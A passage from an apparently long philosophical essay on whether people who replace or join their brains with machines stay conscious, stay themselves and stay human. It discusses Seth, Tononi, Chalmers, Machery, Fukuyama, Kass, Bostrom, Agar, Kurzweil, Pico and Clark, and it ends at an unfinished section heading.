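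Functionalists also disagree with Seth about simulation. Seth points out that some biological functions, such as digestion, require particular materials, and a computer simulation of a stomach digests nothing. In the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a reader replies that although a simulated hurricane doesn't get you wet, a simulated calculator does add. Neither side has shown whether consciousness is more like digestion or arithmetic.

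In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If Kleiner is right, engineers might be able to build those properties into replacement parts. Someone who accepted Seth's view could then still hope to remain conscious after replacing her neurons, though not with ordinary computer chips.

The doubts about consciousness add to the doubts about identity. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the chips would copy everything relevant, and a 90 per cent chance that her brain would still support consciousness if they did. The chance of both is 72 per cent. If she also thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the conscious person who woke up would be her, her chance of surviving in this way is about 50 per cent. She could add a little for the possibility that imperfect chips would also work.

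### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, implies that replacing neurons with chips might not preserve consciousness, even if the chips worked exactly as the neurons did. The theory holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and in particular on phi, a measure of how much the whole system does beyond what its parts would do separately. Two machines could give the same answers to every question even though one had a high phi and the other had almost none.

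On this theory, it matters how engineers build the replacement. If they replaced each neuron with a separate chip that had the same physical connections, the brain might keep its phi and the woman might stay conscious. If a conventional computer simulated all her neurons, the relevant connections would be those between its transistors, which are nothing like the connections in a brain. Tononi and Christof Koch have argued that such a simulation wouldn't be conscious, even if it talked exactly as she did.

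Chalmers disagrees. He thinks his argument still works if tiny people replace the neurons and then gradually take over one another's jobs, until a single worker does everything and keeps the records on paper. The whole arrangement, though not the worker, would have the woman's experiences. Many people find this absurd. Chalmers answers that a mass of neurons does produce consciousness, even though that also seems absurd.

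A functionalist can object that Tononi's theory allows experience to disappear without affecting anything a person says, which is what made Joe's case strange. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher phi than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepts that a suitable grid would be conscious. Many researchers reject the theory, but someone who takes it seriously has a reason to prefer separate artificial neurons to a simulation.

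### Schneider's chip test

Schneider thinks experiments could show whether chips can support consciousness. In the chip test, which Turner and Schneider describe, surgeons remove tissue from a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness and put a chip in its place. Researchers then check whether the patient has lost that aspect. If she says that half of what she used to see has gone, the chip has failed as a substitute, and chips of that sort may not be "the right stuff". Researchers could also test whether a chip restores conscious experience that a patient has already lost through injury.

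The difficulty is that the chip influences what the patient says. The parts of her brain that produce speech rely on signals from the areas that process vision. If the chip sends them the same signals the old tissue would have sent, she will say that everything looks normal, whether or not she can see anything. Chalmers similarly says that flipping the switch in his own thought experiment would be pointless, because we already know that he would report no change.

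If the patient reported a loss, the chip might just be sending the wrong signals, and a better silicon chip might fix the problem. So one such report would be weak evidence that silicon can't support consciousness.

The test might still help with the dispute between Seth and the functionalists. If engineers made chips that matched neurons on every measurement they could take, and patients kept reporting losses, this would be good evidence that neurons do something important that the measurements missed. If patients never reported losses, the chips would probably be doing everything relevant that neurons do. The test can therefore check Chalmers's assumption that chips can copy neurons, but not his conclusion that a perfect copy would be conscious.

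No existing implant can settle even the question about copying, because none of them replaces the tissue that supports a person's experience. Noland Arbaugh's implant reads signals from his living motor cortex. Cochlear implants let many deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, but a living brain still processes the signals. Even a complete artificial hippocampus would provide little evidence. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Molaison could hardly form new memories afterwards, but he was awake, talked to people and did crosswords. If people can be conscious without a working hippocampus, a patient who stayed conscious with an artificial one would not show that the chip supported her consciousness.

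### Shevlin and Suleyman on conscious machines

The question of whether silicon can support consciousness also arises for AI systems that were never part of a brain. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes two opposing views, one of them from Henry Shevlin, Google DeepMind's in-house philosopher. He thinks evidence of sophisticated cognition, and potentially of consciousness, in AI systems is increasing quickly. He expects a tipping point at which a large share of researchers, perhaps most, will think AI systems will soon be serious candidates for consciousness.

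Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, says that AI systems are not conscious. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, cites Seth to support his claim that consciousness is very likely biological. He adds that language models, unlike organisms, have no drive to stay alive and keep themselves stable. The Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reports that he would change his mind if new evidence emerged, but that he thinks developing conscious AI would be reckless.

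Shevlin and Suleyman disagree less than they seem to. Shevlin is predicting what researchers will think, and a system they consider a serious candidate for consciousness may turn out not to be conscious. Suleyman concedes that the science isn't settled, which supports "very likely" better than it supports his flat denial. He is more convincing about what AI systems say. Anthropic trained Claude on a document that treats Claude's consciousness as uncertain, so Claude unsurprisingly expresses uncertainty. Claude would probably say the same things whether or not it was conscious, much as a patient with a perfect chip would say she could see.

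Even if Suleyman is right about language models, chips might still preserve a woman's consciousness. A language model doesn't have the organisation of a human brain, so Chalmers's principle doesn't imply that it is conscious. The woman's new brain would have that organisation if the chips worked, and she might still have a body to keep alive. If a language model did turn out to be conscious, that would show that silicon can support some kind of experience, but not that her own chips could support hers.

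## How much can be changed before someone is no longer human

Someone who merged with a machine might survive and stay conscious but stop being human, as Gregor Samsa did when he woke up as an insect. But the philosopher David Wiggins, following Aristotle, held that a human being can't exist without being human, so Gregor would have ceased to exist when he stopped being human. Okasha, in *Darwinian Metaphysics*, distinguishes this claim from claims about what makes something human. Being enrolled somewhere makes someone a student, for example, but people can stop being students without dying.

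If Wiggins is right, ceasing to be human would be as bad for the woman as death, but if he is wrong, it could matter a great deal or hardly at all. Either way, we need to know what she would have to lose to no longer be human.

### Whether there is a human essence

Gold has an essence. Every atom with 79 protons is gold, nothing else is, and the number of protons explains why gold looks and behaves as it does. If humans had an essence like this, every human would have some internal feature that nothing else had, and a person would stop being human when she lost it.

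The philosopher of biology David Hull argued that no species has a defining essence. Evolution depends on variation, which mutation and the reshuffling of genes keep producing. A trait shared by every member of a species and no other organism is therefore rare, and where one exists it is a temporary accident. Some people lack legs, internal organs or the capacity for language, and they are still human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* adds that humans need not even have a genetic property in common.

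Species also differ from gold in having a history. An atom of gold could form anywhere, but a species continues only where parents pass on their traits to offspring. Creatures just like us that evolved on a distant planet would not belong to *Homo sapiens*, because they would not be related to us. Devitt (2018), in *Historical biological essentialism*, reports a consensus among philosophers of biology that an organism belongs to its species because of its history, and not because of anything inside it. Devitt himself has defended the minority view that internal features matter too.

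Hull concluded that we should be suspicious of talk about human nature, and the biologist Michael Ghiselin called human nature a superstition. Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts Hull's argument against essences but thinks a weaker notion survives it. He defines human nature as the properties that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved, such as walking on two legs, being startled by sudden noises and being able to speak. He compares describing it to writing the entry for a bird in a field guide. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but that belief isn't part of human nature because people learn it from experience. Shame probably is part of it, because it seems to have developed from an emotion that our ancestors shared with the great apes.

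On Machery's account, human nature can change, other animals can share parts of it, and there is nothing wrong with a person who lacks some of it. The account is not a test of who is human, so the woman can't use it to find out whether an operation would end her humanity. We could use it to find out whether a technology had changed human nature. If most people had implants that suppressed fear, fear would no longer be part of human nature. Perfect memory from implants would not become part of it, even if most people had it, because evolution would not have produced it.

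The philosopher Tim Lewens, writing in New Humanist (2016), finds even this weaker notion arbitrary. Natural selection sometimes makes a trait nearly universal, but it also maintains differences. One marine crustacean has three kinds of male: large ones that guard harems, small ones that dart in to mate, and others that get past the guards by looking like females. All three evolved, so it is unclear why only the traits most members share should count as the species' nature. Machery answers that social scientists already study human differences closely, and that a term for the similarities is useful. This is a reasonable defence of the term, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to preserve the shared traits.

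### Four accounts of being human

On the account closest to biology, a being is human if its parents were. Lewens compares this to membership of the Royal Family, which depends on who someone's parents are, so a prince with a mechanical heart is still a prince. On this account, an implant can't stop a woman being human, because it can't change her ancestry. Her distant descendants might still form a new species.

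If a machine built an exact flesh-and-blood duplicate of the woman, the duplicate would fail the test of descent because nobody had given birth to her, yet it would be odd to deny that she was human. Hull suggested that an artificial being might count as a member of our species if it could have children with ordinary humans. This test would admit a duplicate of a thirty-year-old woman but apparently exclude a duplicate of her grandmother, who is too old to have children. An upload would fail both tests, since it has no parents in the ordinary sense and can't have children with anyone.

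On another account, a being is human if it has enough of the traits typical of humans. No single trait is necessary, so people without legs or speech still qualify. If the list has ten traits and seven are enough, an upload might qualify if eight of the traits concern the mind, but would fail if eight concern the body. The result depends on which traits are listed, an objection Hull made to cluster definitions in general. He pointed out that biologists who sort organisms purely by which traits occur together can divide them into species in indefinitely many ways. Defenders of the account need a reason to prefer one list to another, which counting traits doesn't provide.

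In *Our Posthuman Future* (Fukuyama, 2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama considers the objection that evolution produced our emotional responses by accident, so nobody can insist that we keep them. He replies that humans have an essential quality, which he calls Factor X, that entitles us to a higher moral status than the rest of nature. According to a review in The Christian Century, Factor X consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. The reviewer thinks this list is too thin and asks about faith, hope and love.

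Fukuyama's Factor X is a moral core rather than a biological one, and it may not pick out humans at all. Immanuel Kant was interested in people mainly as rational beings, and thought there could be rational beings of other kinds. Thomas Aquinas put humans in the same category as angels and God. But a newborn baby can't reason, speak or make moral choices. Fukuyama could say the baby has Factor X because it belongs to a species whose adults usually have these abilities, though he would then be relying on descent. Otherwise, he has to deny the baby the status he wants to protect.

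The last account ties being human to a form of life in which people are born rather than made, depend on one another, grow old and die. The bioethicist Leon Kass thinks we should respect the nature we have been given. He says that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be too. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks it matters that nobody else designed us. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (Ross, 2020) presents a related view, that mortality, ignorance and suffering define the human condition because nobody can put them off for ever.

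This account describes most human lives well, but it is a poor test of whether someone is human. If a drug stopped a forty-year-old woman from ageing, few people would say she was no longer human. She could still die in an accident, and she would still need her friends. The account is more plausible as a claim about what makes human lives valuable than about which beings are human.

The accounts agree about simple devices but give different verdicts on the radical cases:

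| Account | Assistant or cursor implant | Memory chip | Gradual replacement | Scan and copy | Joined brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Human | Human | Human, if she is still the same organism | The copy is not human, but an unharmed original is | Human, though the artificial part is not |
| Typical traits | Human | Human | Human if her body and behaviour stay much the same | Depends on how many of the traits are bodily | Less human as her abilities become less typical |
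| Moral core | Human | Human | Human if she still reasons, chooses and feels | The copy counts as human if it does these things | Human if she still makes her own choices |
| Form of life | Human | Human | Human while her body ages and dies, doubtful otherwise | The copy is not human, because someone made it and it need not die | Doubtful if she no longer depends on people |

The moral core is the only one of the four criteria by which an upload could clearly be human. The upload would have to feel emotions rather than only behave as if it did, so whether it is human by this criterion depends on whether computers can be conscious.

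### Replacing a brain 1 per cent at a time

Dave, the man in Chalmers's example, has 1 per cent of his brain replaced with silicon each month until none of the original is left. Chalmers used the case to argue that Dave survives. One can argue in the same way that he stays human:

1. Dave is human when none of his brain is silicon.
2. If he is human at any stage, he is still human after surgeons replace another 1 per cent.
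3. So he is human when all of it is silicon.

This question has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap. A heap of sand always seems to still be a heap after one grain is removed, but someone who keeps removing grains eventually has no heap left.

The argument also works backwards. Suppose a being with a wholly silicon brain isn't human. Replacing 1 per cent of the silicon with living tissue doesn't seem to make it human, and neither does replacing the next 1 per cent. A hundred such steps lead to the conclusion that Dave wasn't human before his first operation. Because the same reasoning can lead to opposite conclusions depending on where one starts, it can't be trusted to settle the matter. Something must be wrong with the second premise, but philosophers disagree about what.

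Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of the view that vague words, such as "human", have sharp boundaries that we can't know. On this view, someone might be human with 63 per cent silicon but not with 64. Williamson argues that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, and that slightly different use would have put the boundary somewhere else. Anyone who guessed the right percentage would therefore be right by luck rather than knowledge.

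Positing an exact cutoff has the large advantage of keeping ordinary logic intact. But it is hard to believe that our use of "human" has already set the cutoff at 63 per cent. People argue about real heaps, whereas nobody has ever had to apply "human" to a person whose brain is partly silicon.

On a second view, there is a range of borderline cases in which it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that Dave is human. Ross seems to have this in mind when he describes people who make enough small changes that they are "no longer unambiguously human". One way to develop the idea is to let truth come in degrees. Suppose that "Dave is human" is completely true at the start and completely false at the end, and loses 0.01 of its truth with each operation. Then each instance of the second premise is 0.99 true, which is why we are inclined to accept all of them. But the shortfalls add up:

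100 × 0.01 = 1

After a hundred steps, the argument no longer guarantees that its conclusion is even partly true. This explains how every step can be convincing and the conclusion can still be false.

A problem for this view is that the borderline cases have to begin somewhere. If Dave is definitely human with up to 30 per cent of him changed and a borderline case from 31 per cent, there is still a sharp line, just in a different place. Defenders of the view usually say that the edges of the borderline range are vague too. Parfit thought something similar about personal identity, and the view is at least more believable here than a hidden boundary at 63 per cent.

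The difference between these two views would matter to Dave. If there is a hidden line, he could cross it without knowing, so he should stop early if he cares a great deal about staying human. If there is only a borderline range, there is no hidden fact for him to get wrong. A law about who counts as human might still need a cut-off, but legislators would have to choose one, as they do with the voting age.

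A third response is that the percentage of silicon is the wrong thing to measure. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 69 billion of our 86 billion neurons, or 80 per cent. In 2014 doctors in China reported on a 24-year-old woman who had been born without one. She walked unsteadily and her speech was slightly slurred, but she was married and had a daughter. Damage to a much smaller region in the brainstem can leave someone in a permanent coma. If surgeons replaced Dave's cerebellum with silicon, they would have replaced 80 per cent of his neurons but might have changed very little that anyone cares about.

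All four accounts support this response to some extent. Under the descent account, the proportion of silicon is irrelevant. Under the moral core account, Dave's humanity depends on what he can do and feel, so a change to 2 per cent of his brain that removed his sympathy for other people would threaten it more than a faithful replacement of all the rest. Changing the measure directs attention to the changes that might matter rather than to how much of a brain is silicon, but the boundary is still vague because sympathy can also fade by degrees.

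These responses all allow for a difference between the beginning and the end, as there is in our own ancestry. *Homo sapiens* split from related populations about 150,000 years ago, or some 6,000 mothers back if each generation took 25 years. The line of mothers continues for roughly a quarter of a million generations, back to an ape whose other descendants include chimpanzees. No mother in the line belonged to an obviously different species from her own child. Yet we can know that the ape was not human and we are without identifying the first human. Similarly, Dave might be right that the first operation would not matter and that a hundred would matter very much, even if he could not say which one mattered.

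### Whether ceasing to be human would be a loss

The word "human" classifies beings, and a change in classification isn't bad in itself. The characters in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* develop in bottles from human eggs and sperm, so they are human by descent. Their rulers have conditioned most of them to want nothing but comfort, and few readers envy them. Kass warns that people who mastered their own nature would end up like this, each of them "a contented cow". These people would still be members of our species. Conversely, an upload that loved its family and worked on problems it cared about might have lost little besides its place in the species. So if the woman would lose something by ceasing to be human, we should be able to say what it is.

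Belonging to the human species may matter in itself. In "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought that a human who agreed and helped them would have misunderstood something, and that it would be fair to ask which side that person was on. Such loyalty doesn't require humans to be better than anyone else, just as loving one's family doesn't require it to be exceptional. But it seems to be a reason to stand by other humans, and someone could do that after she had stopped being one, as people can remain loyal to a country after emigrating.

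Kass has argued that mortality is also worth keeping. In a 2001 essay, "L'Chaim and Its Limits", he wrote that knowing our time is short makes us take life seriously, and he doubted that a longer life would be a better one. He asked whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more games. Turner and Schneider mention Daniel Callahan, who similarly opposes attempts to extend the human lifespan or control ageing. They also mention the worry that without our limitations and vulnerabilities we would lose traits such as humility.

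Kass is partly right, since deadlines do get people to finish things. But *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) points out that life expectancy is already three times what it was in the Pleistocene. Much of that gain comes from fewer children dying, but many more people also reach old age, and they don't seem to take their lives less seriously than people who expected to die at fifty. Kass needs to explain why a hundred and sixty years would be too many if eighty are not. His argument is stronger against living for ever, but no machine could guarantee that.

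Bostrom also objects to Kass's respect for what nature has given us. Nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and human nature includes tendencies towards murder, rape and racism. Kass could reply that we may heal what is damaged without redesigning what is healthy. Lewens explains why it is hard to base this distinction on nature. Children with the disease phenylketonuria develop severe learning difficulties unless they eat a special diet. If the diet lets their natural capacities flourish, then "natural capacities" seems to mean whatever a person could achieve with the right technology, including a brain chip.

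Habermas worries about people whom others have designed. Someone who knew that her parents had programmed her inherited traits might feel less free to choose her own life, and might not have an equal relationship with them. Bostrom replies that she would have as much choice as if chance had selected her genes, and perhaps more, since health and intelligence add more options than they remove. This answers the worry about freedom better than the worry about equality. A violinist whose parents chose her talent may have plenty of options and still resent that they chose it for her.

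Habermas's argument would apply to parents who put chips in their babies' brains, or to a company that edited an upload before waking it. It would not apply to an adult who chooses her own implant, unless someone else later took control of it. Turner and Schneider describe cyberpunk novels in which governments and corporations hack people's thoughts and cut off access to their implants. They call this dehumanising, and it would be, even if the implants themselves did not make their users any less human.

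### Bostrom on posthuman dignity

Fukuyama is concerned about how enhancement would affect society as well as the person enhanced. Liberal democracy depends on the idea that everyone has equal dignity, and he fears this idea would not last if some people engineered themselves into something superior. Babies, people with severe disabilities and anyone who declined enhancement might then lose the moral status they now have.

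Bostrom replies that dignity has two meanings. It can mean moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, or it can mean worthiness or excellence, which people have to very different degrees. He argues that posthumans, beings made or descended from humans, with capacities far greater than ours, could have dignity in both senses.

Bostrom argues that Western societies could extend full moral status to posthumans without taking it from anyone else, as they did when they extended it to men without property, women and people who are not white. He says Fukuyama seems to assume that there is a fixed amount of recognition to share. He adds that people who differ greatly in strength and intelligence already live together under the same laws, and that the tallest 90% of the population don't enslave the shortest 10%, although they could.

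This is convincing for modest enhancements. A society that includes both chess grandmasters and people who can't learn the rules could probably include people with excellent artificial memories. It is less convincing for the joined brain, in which a living brain is connected to a vastly larger artificial system. Tall people have reason not to mistreat short people, because they need them as colleagues, customers and relatives, and couldn't be sure of winning a fight with them. Beings as far above us as we are above mice might not have either reason to restrain themselves. Bostrom partly concedes this, saying that anyone who wanted to create a being capable of taking over the planet would have to make sure it had humane inclinations.

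Bostrom also argues that we might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, because we read and write, live in cities, telephone one another and know that stars are clouds of gas lit by nuclear fusion. He says these changes haven't made us base or unworthy.

 

Bostrom's later essay *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008) treats this kind of dignity as a quality that comes in degrees and that things other than humans can have. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that he borrows the idea from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai but ignores passages in which Kolnai warns against the sort of posthuman world Bostrom imagines.

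Bostrom shows that nobody can dismiss posthumans as degraded just because they would not be human. In his view, dignity depends on what someone is and could become, not on their origins. But if a woman were turned into a posthuman, the posthuman could have full dignity and still have lost what the woman cared about.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes that loss the centre of his argument in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He doesn't object to moderate enhancement, which improves people's abilities to levels within or close to the existing human range. But he thinks radical enhancement, which takes important abilities far beyond that range, would destroy much of what people value, because they value it from a human point of view.

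Agar uses sport to explain this. Spectators can roughly imagine what it is like to run a marathon in a little over two hours, because they have run and got tired themselves. They couldn't do this with a being that covered the distance in a few minutes, so its performance would interest them less, even though it was objectively much better. Agar thinks that many of our achievements and relationships matter to us in the same way. Suppose a woman plays the cello in an amateur quartet with three old friends. After radical enhancement, she might find the music as simple as a nursery rhyme and know what each friend was about to say, so she would have little reason to keep playing with them.

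The obvious reply is that she would find better things to do. Children lose interest in their toys when they grow up, and we don't usually think growing up is a tragedy. Bostrom makes this comparison in the title of his essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", and it is a fair challenge to Agar. If the woman came to love music that no human could follow, and played it with friends who could, her life might be richer than before.

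However, a child's parents and teachers have grown up and can tell her something about what it is like, while nobody can tell the woman what becoming posthuman is like. Children also keep many of their attachments as they grow up, including the one to their parents, but a change large enough to make the woman's friends boring might not leave much of her affection for them. The comparison shows that outgrowing what one values can be good, but not that it would be good in this case.

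Someone considering radical enhancement could not decide whether it was worthwhile by asking people who had already changed. Agar compares radical enhancement to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless duplicates who are content with their new condition. Their contentment gives the remaining humans no reason to join them. A change that alters someone's values tends to make her approve of the result, even if she had no good reason to want it beforehand. Posthumans might also be right not to want to go back. Their satisfaction would show that the life suited them, but not that it was worth what the earlier person gave up.

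Agar's threshold is vague, and small steps could carry someone across it. If the woman improved her memory by 10 per cent a year, no single year's change would seem radical, but after fifty years her memory would be about 117 times as good. To avoid being misled, she could compare herself with what humans can do, as Agar's definition requires, instead of with what she could do the year before.

The threshold also doesn't depend on what a brain is made of. If Dave's silicon brain does exactly what his old one did, he hasn't undergone radical enhancement, and he can enjoy his friends and hobbies as much as ever. A woman whom genetic engineers had made a thousand times more intelligent would be well past the threshold, even if her brain was entirely biological. Of the six test cases, Agar has most reason to fear the joined brain, which is also the one people would probably need if they wanted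 to keep up with a superintelligence.

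## The reply that going beyond limits is what makes us human

Kass, Fukuyama and Agar think people could lose something important by going too far beyond human limits. Ray Kurzweil disagrees because he thinks going beyond limits is what makes us human. In his view, a woman who joined her brain to a vast artificial system would not become less human, because she would be carrying on a very old human habit.

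### Kurzweil's definition

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil imagines an argument with an environmentalist called Bill. Bill objects that replacing the entire body and brain with machines would leave no human being, and that our limitations are part of our humanness. Kurzweil answers that the essence of being human is "our ability to reach beyond our limitations", and notes that people didn't stay on the ground, or even on the planet. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the book's opening chapter, applies the same idea to humanity as a whole. Kurzweil writes there that our species "inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach", and that this quality will remain unmistakably human after the Singularity.

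He means this to cover enormous changes. He expected that by the early 2030s microscopic robots would let people live without a heart, lungs, liver, kidneys or stomach, keeping only their skin, skeleton, sense organs and brain. He also expected that by the 2040s the artificial part of our intelligence would be billions of times more capable than the biological part. If it were a billion times more capable, a woman's biological brain would contribute about as much to her thinking as 86 of her 86 billion neurons do now. Kurzweil would still call her human, and he dislikes the word "posthuman" because he doesn't see where anyone could draw the line.

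He still held this view in November 2026, when he told Fortune, "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." He now advises Subsense, which hopes to connect brains to computers with inhaled particles. This gives him an interest in people accepting his definition, though he held it long before he took the job.

The best case for Kurzweil's definition starts from the fact that human limitations keep changing. This is a problem for the view he complained of in an interview for AFB, the American Foundation for the Blind, a "fundamentalist humanism" that defines humans by their limitations and sees something wrong in overcoming them. People once couldn't cross an ocean, protect a child from smallpox, or learn what a stranger had thought a thousand years earlier, and nobody believes that they became less human when they learned to do these things. A list of limits that fitted people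 in one century would be wrong about people in another, but people in both centuries looked for ways around their limits. If anything has stayed the same throughout human history, this search seems a better candidate than any particular limit.

### Pico's chameleon and Clark's cyborg

The idea that humans have no fixed limits is much older than computers. In *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, Pico della Mirandola tells a story in which God decides to make man only after finishing the world and assigning every other kind of creature its place. God has no pattern left for man, so he gives him no nature of his own. Other beings must live within God's laws, but Adam may decide the limits of his own nature. Pico calls man a chameleon, able to sink to the level of the beasts or rise to the level of the divine.

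Pico wrote the speech in 1486, when he was twenty-three, to introduce 900 theses that he wanted to debate in Rome. The pope stopped the debate, and Pico never gave the speech. It got its misleading title only after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giovanni Pico della Mirandola*, he wanted to persuade people to turn themselves into angels through magic and Kabbalah, a Jewish mystical tradition, and dignity was not his subject.

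This makes Pico a closer ancestor of Kurzweil than the title suggests, since both recommend a technique for becoming something greater than we are. Pico supports Kurzweil's claim that humans can remake themselves, but he contradicts the claim that the result is always human. Pico says that someone who gives in to his appetites is "a plant and not a man", and that a philosopher guided by reason is a heavenly being and not of this earth. When we climb all the way to God, he says, "we shall no longer be ourselves".

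Andy Clark defends a version of the idea that relies on evidence about the mind instead of a story about God. In *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, Clark (2000) describes the brain as good at completing patterns and bad at long chains of reasoning. We recognise a song from its first bars, but few of us can multiply 667 by 999 in our heads. With pen and paper, we can break the problem into steps we already know how to do, starting with 9 times 7, and write down each result until we reach 666,333. Clark thinks humans have extended their thinking in this way ever since they learned to speak and count. He suggests that we can do this because our brains are unusually plastic and our childhoods unusually long, so each brain develops around the language and tools available to it. He doubts that humans have a fixed nature to which tools and culture are merely added.

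He developed the essay into a book, *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003). A First Things article of the same title quotes the book's claim that the human mind has not been restricted to the "biological skinbag" since at least the time people first spoke meaningful words.

If Clark is right, a woman who starts to rely on a machine is doing what human brains developed to do. However, he also says that our tools typically complement the brain rather than replicate it. A pen and paper are useful because they do what the brain does badly, while the brain keeps doing what it does well. His evidence therefore applies much better to extending a mind than to replacing a brain or making it a billionth part of something else.

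### The argument and its first premise

Kurzweil never sets out his reply as a formal argument, but it seems to run like this:

1. Humans characteristically overcome their limits.
2. Whatever is characteristic of humans is what makes them human.
3. So a person who overcomes any limit, however large, is still human.

The first premise is true of humanity in general, but not of every human. A newborn hasn't overcome any limits, and a man with advanced dementia may never overcome one again. Plenty of healthy adults are content with what they can already do. If the people in a village decided their tools were good enough and stopped looking for better ones, they would still be human.

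Other animals overcome limits too. New Caledonian crows make hooks out of twigs to reach grubs that their beaks can't. Our ancestors, most of them not *Homo sapiens*, made stone handaxes for more than a million years. Clark claims only that we build tools into our thinking more than any other creature does. Erickson (2004), in *Review of Andy Clark, Natural-Born Cyborgs*, summarises the later book as saying that this capacity is what sets humans apart, but a difference of degree can do that only if it is very large.

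Kurzweil could reply that going beyond limits is what makes us human. Unlike crows, humans get from hooks to telescopes, because each generation starts with what earlier ones found out, and this open-ended accumulation may well be unique to us. To include the baby and the villagers, he could use another definition in his book, that being human means belonging to a civilisation that tries to extend its boundaries. The baby belongs to such a civilisation even though she hasn't extended anything yet, and so do the villagers if we count them as part of a wider humanity.

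This is probably the best repair available, but it makes being human depend on which group a person belongs to rather than on what she does. Someone could then overcome every limit she had and still not be human, because she had left the group. We would need to know whether a woman who merged with a machine still belonged to the group, and we couldn't learn that from her having overcome her limits.

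### What is characteristic and what makes something human

Beavers typically build dams, but a zoo beaver that has never built one is still a beaver, and an engineer who dams a river is not a beaver. A trait can be the most striking thing about a species without determining what belongs to it. For the same reason, Machery's field-guide account of human nature is not a test of who is human.

Kurzweil seems to choose overcoming limits as the trait that makes us human because he admires it. Humans are the only animals that cook, and nearly every human society does it, but nobody has argued that a person remains human as long as she cooks. People also gossip, bury their dead, take revenge and get attached to the places where they grew up, and some of these things are at least as common as overcoming limits.

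He could say openly that "human" is partly a term of praise, and that going beyond limits matters because it is the best thing about us. Some of what he writes fits this reading better than it fits a definition of "human". He predicts that future machines will be more humanlike than humans are today. His reason is that much of our thinking is petty and derivative, whereas machines would more often think as humans do at their best, as when Einstein discovered general relativity or Beethoven imagined symphonies he could never hear.

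If going beyond limits is what makes us human, then Einstein was more human than the person who delivered his post. Fukuyama fears that enhancement will lead people to believe something like this about one another, so it would be unfortunate if the reply to him implied it. Kurzweil can avoid the implication by separating two uses of the word "human". He could say that everyone who belongs to humanity is equally human, and that some of the things humans do are especially worth continuing. But then a machine could share our best qualities without being human.

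### Two kinds of limit

A pilot at ten thousand metres has overcome a limit on what people can do, but she is still an animal that can't fly without a plane. Most of the achievements that make Kurzweil's reply attractive are like this. People have crossed oceans and walked on the Moon with bodies much like those of their ancestors.

Replacing a person's heart, lungs and eventually brain would change what she is. Kurzweil uses the word "limit" both for limits on what people can do and for the limits that make them the kind of being they are, and his argument depends on moving from the first to the second. People remain human when they overcome the first kind, but it doesn't follow that they would if they overcame the second. A poet can get better at sonnets all her life, but if she drops the fourteen-line limit, the result won't be a sonnet, even if it is a better poem.

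Kurzweil's best answer is that the pilot example makes the distinction look cleaner than it is. Vaccination changes the body from the inside, and it once alarmed people for that reason. In 1802 the cartoonist James Gillray drew newly vaccinated patients with cows sprouting from their arms and faces. Clark adds that learning alters the brain's circuits, so a woman who has learned to read is physically different from what she would otherwise have been. If vaccination and literacy count as changes to what we are, people have long been making such changes without losing their humanity.

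This shows that a change in what we are needn't be a loss, but it leaves open whether some changes would be. Vaccinated and literate people still have hearts, grow old, and do all their thinking with a living brain. The reply was supposed to cover any limit, but applying it to a person whose brain does only a billionth of her thinking means extrapolating a long way from a few small changes.

Kurzweil might insist that there is no place to draw the line between human and nonhuman. In *The Singularity Is Near* he asks whether we should really say that someone with fewer than 650 million nanobots in her body is human and someone with more is not. But this is the puzzle of the heap again, and the lack of a sharp line doesn't mean that both ends of the series are human.

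### Whether the trait could destroy its owner

The decision to merge with a machine could be thoroughly human even if whatever came out of the procedure was not. Similarly, parliaments characteristically make laws, and passing a law that abolished parliament would be a genuine use of that power, even though there would be no parliament afterwards.

Pico seems to accept this when he says that those who reach God will no longer be themselves. So does Nietzsche, in a remark that Kurzweil takes from Max More, the transhumanist who thinks values matter more to survival than memories. Nietzsche wrote that man is a rope stretched over an abyss between animal and overman, his word for a higher being who will come after us. Kurzweil reads this as encouragement to keep advancing, but people usually leave a rope behind once they have crossed it, which suggests that humans would be left behind too.

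The obvious way to repair Kurzweil's reply is to say that a person stays human after a change only if she can still reach beyond her new limits. Some enhancements would fail this condition. If an implant made a woman brilliant at chess and permanently satisfied with that, she would have overcome one limit but lost the tendency to overcome others. By Kurzweil's own standard, the implant would have made her less human. An assistant that made all her decisions for her might do the same.

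He would also have to say whether being human requires people to overcome limits or only to try. In his book he expects the growth of computing to reach a limit in the twenty-second century, whether or not anyone finds a way around the speed of light. If being human required success, people would stop being human when they reached that limit. Requiring only the attempt is more sensible, and he does this when he describes our species as one that seeks to extend its reach.

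Even with these repairs, the trait could survive when the person doesn't. A restless, inventive being might wake up after the operation and immediately start planning its next improvement, but this wouldn't establish that it was the same woman who went in for surgery. Schneider warns that people who enhance themselves too much may end their lives in the process. Her warning is about whether the patient survives, which can't be settled by defining "human".

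### Machines that go beyond their limits

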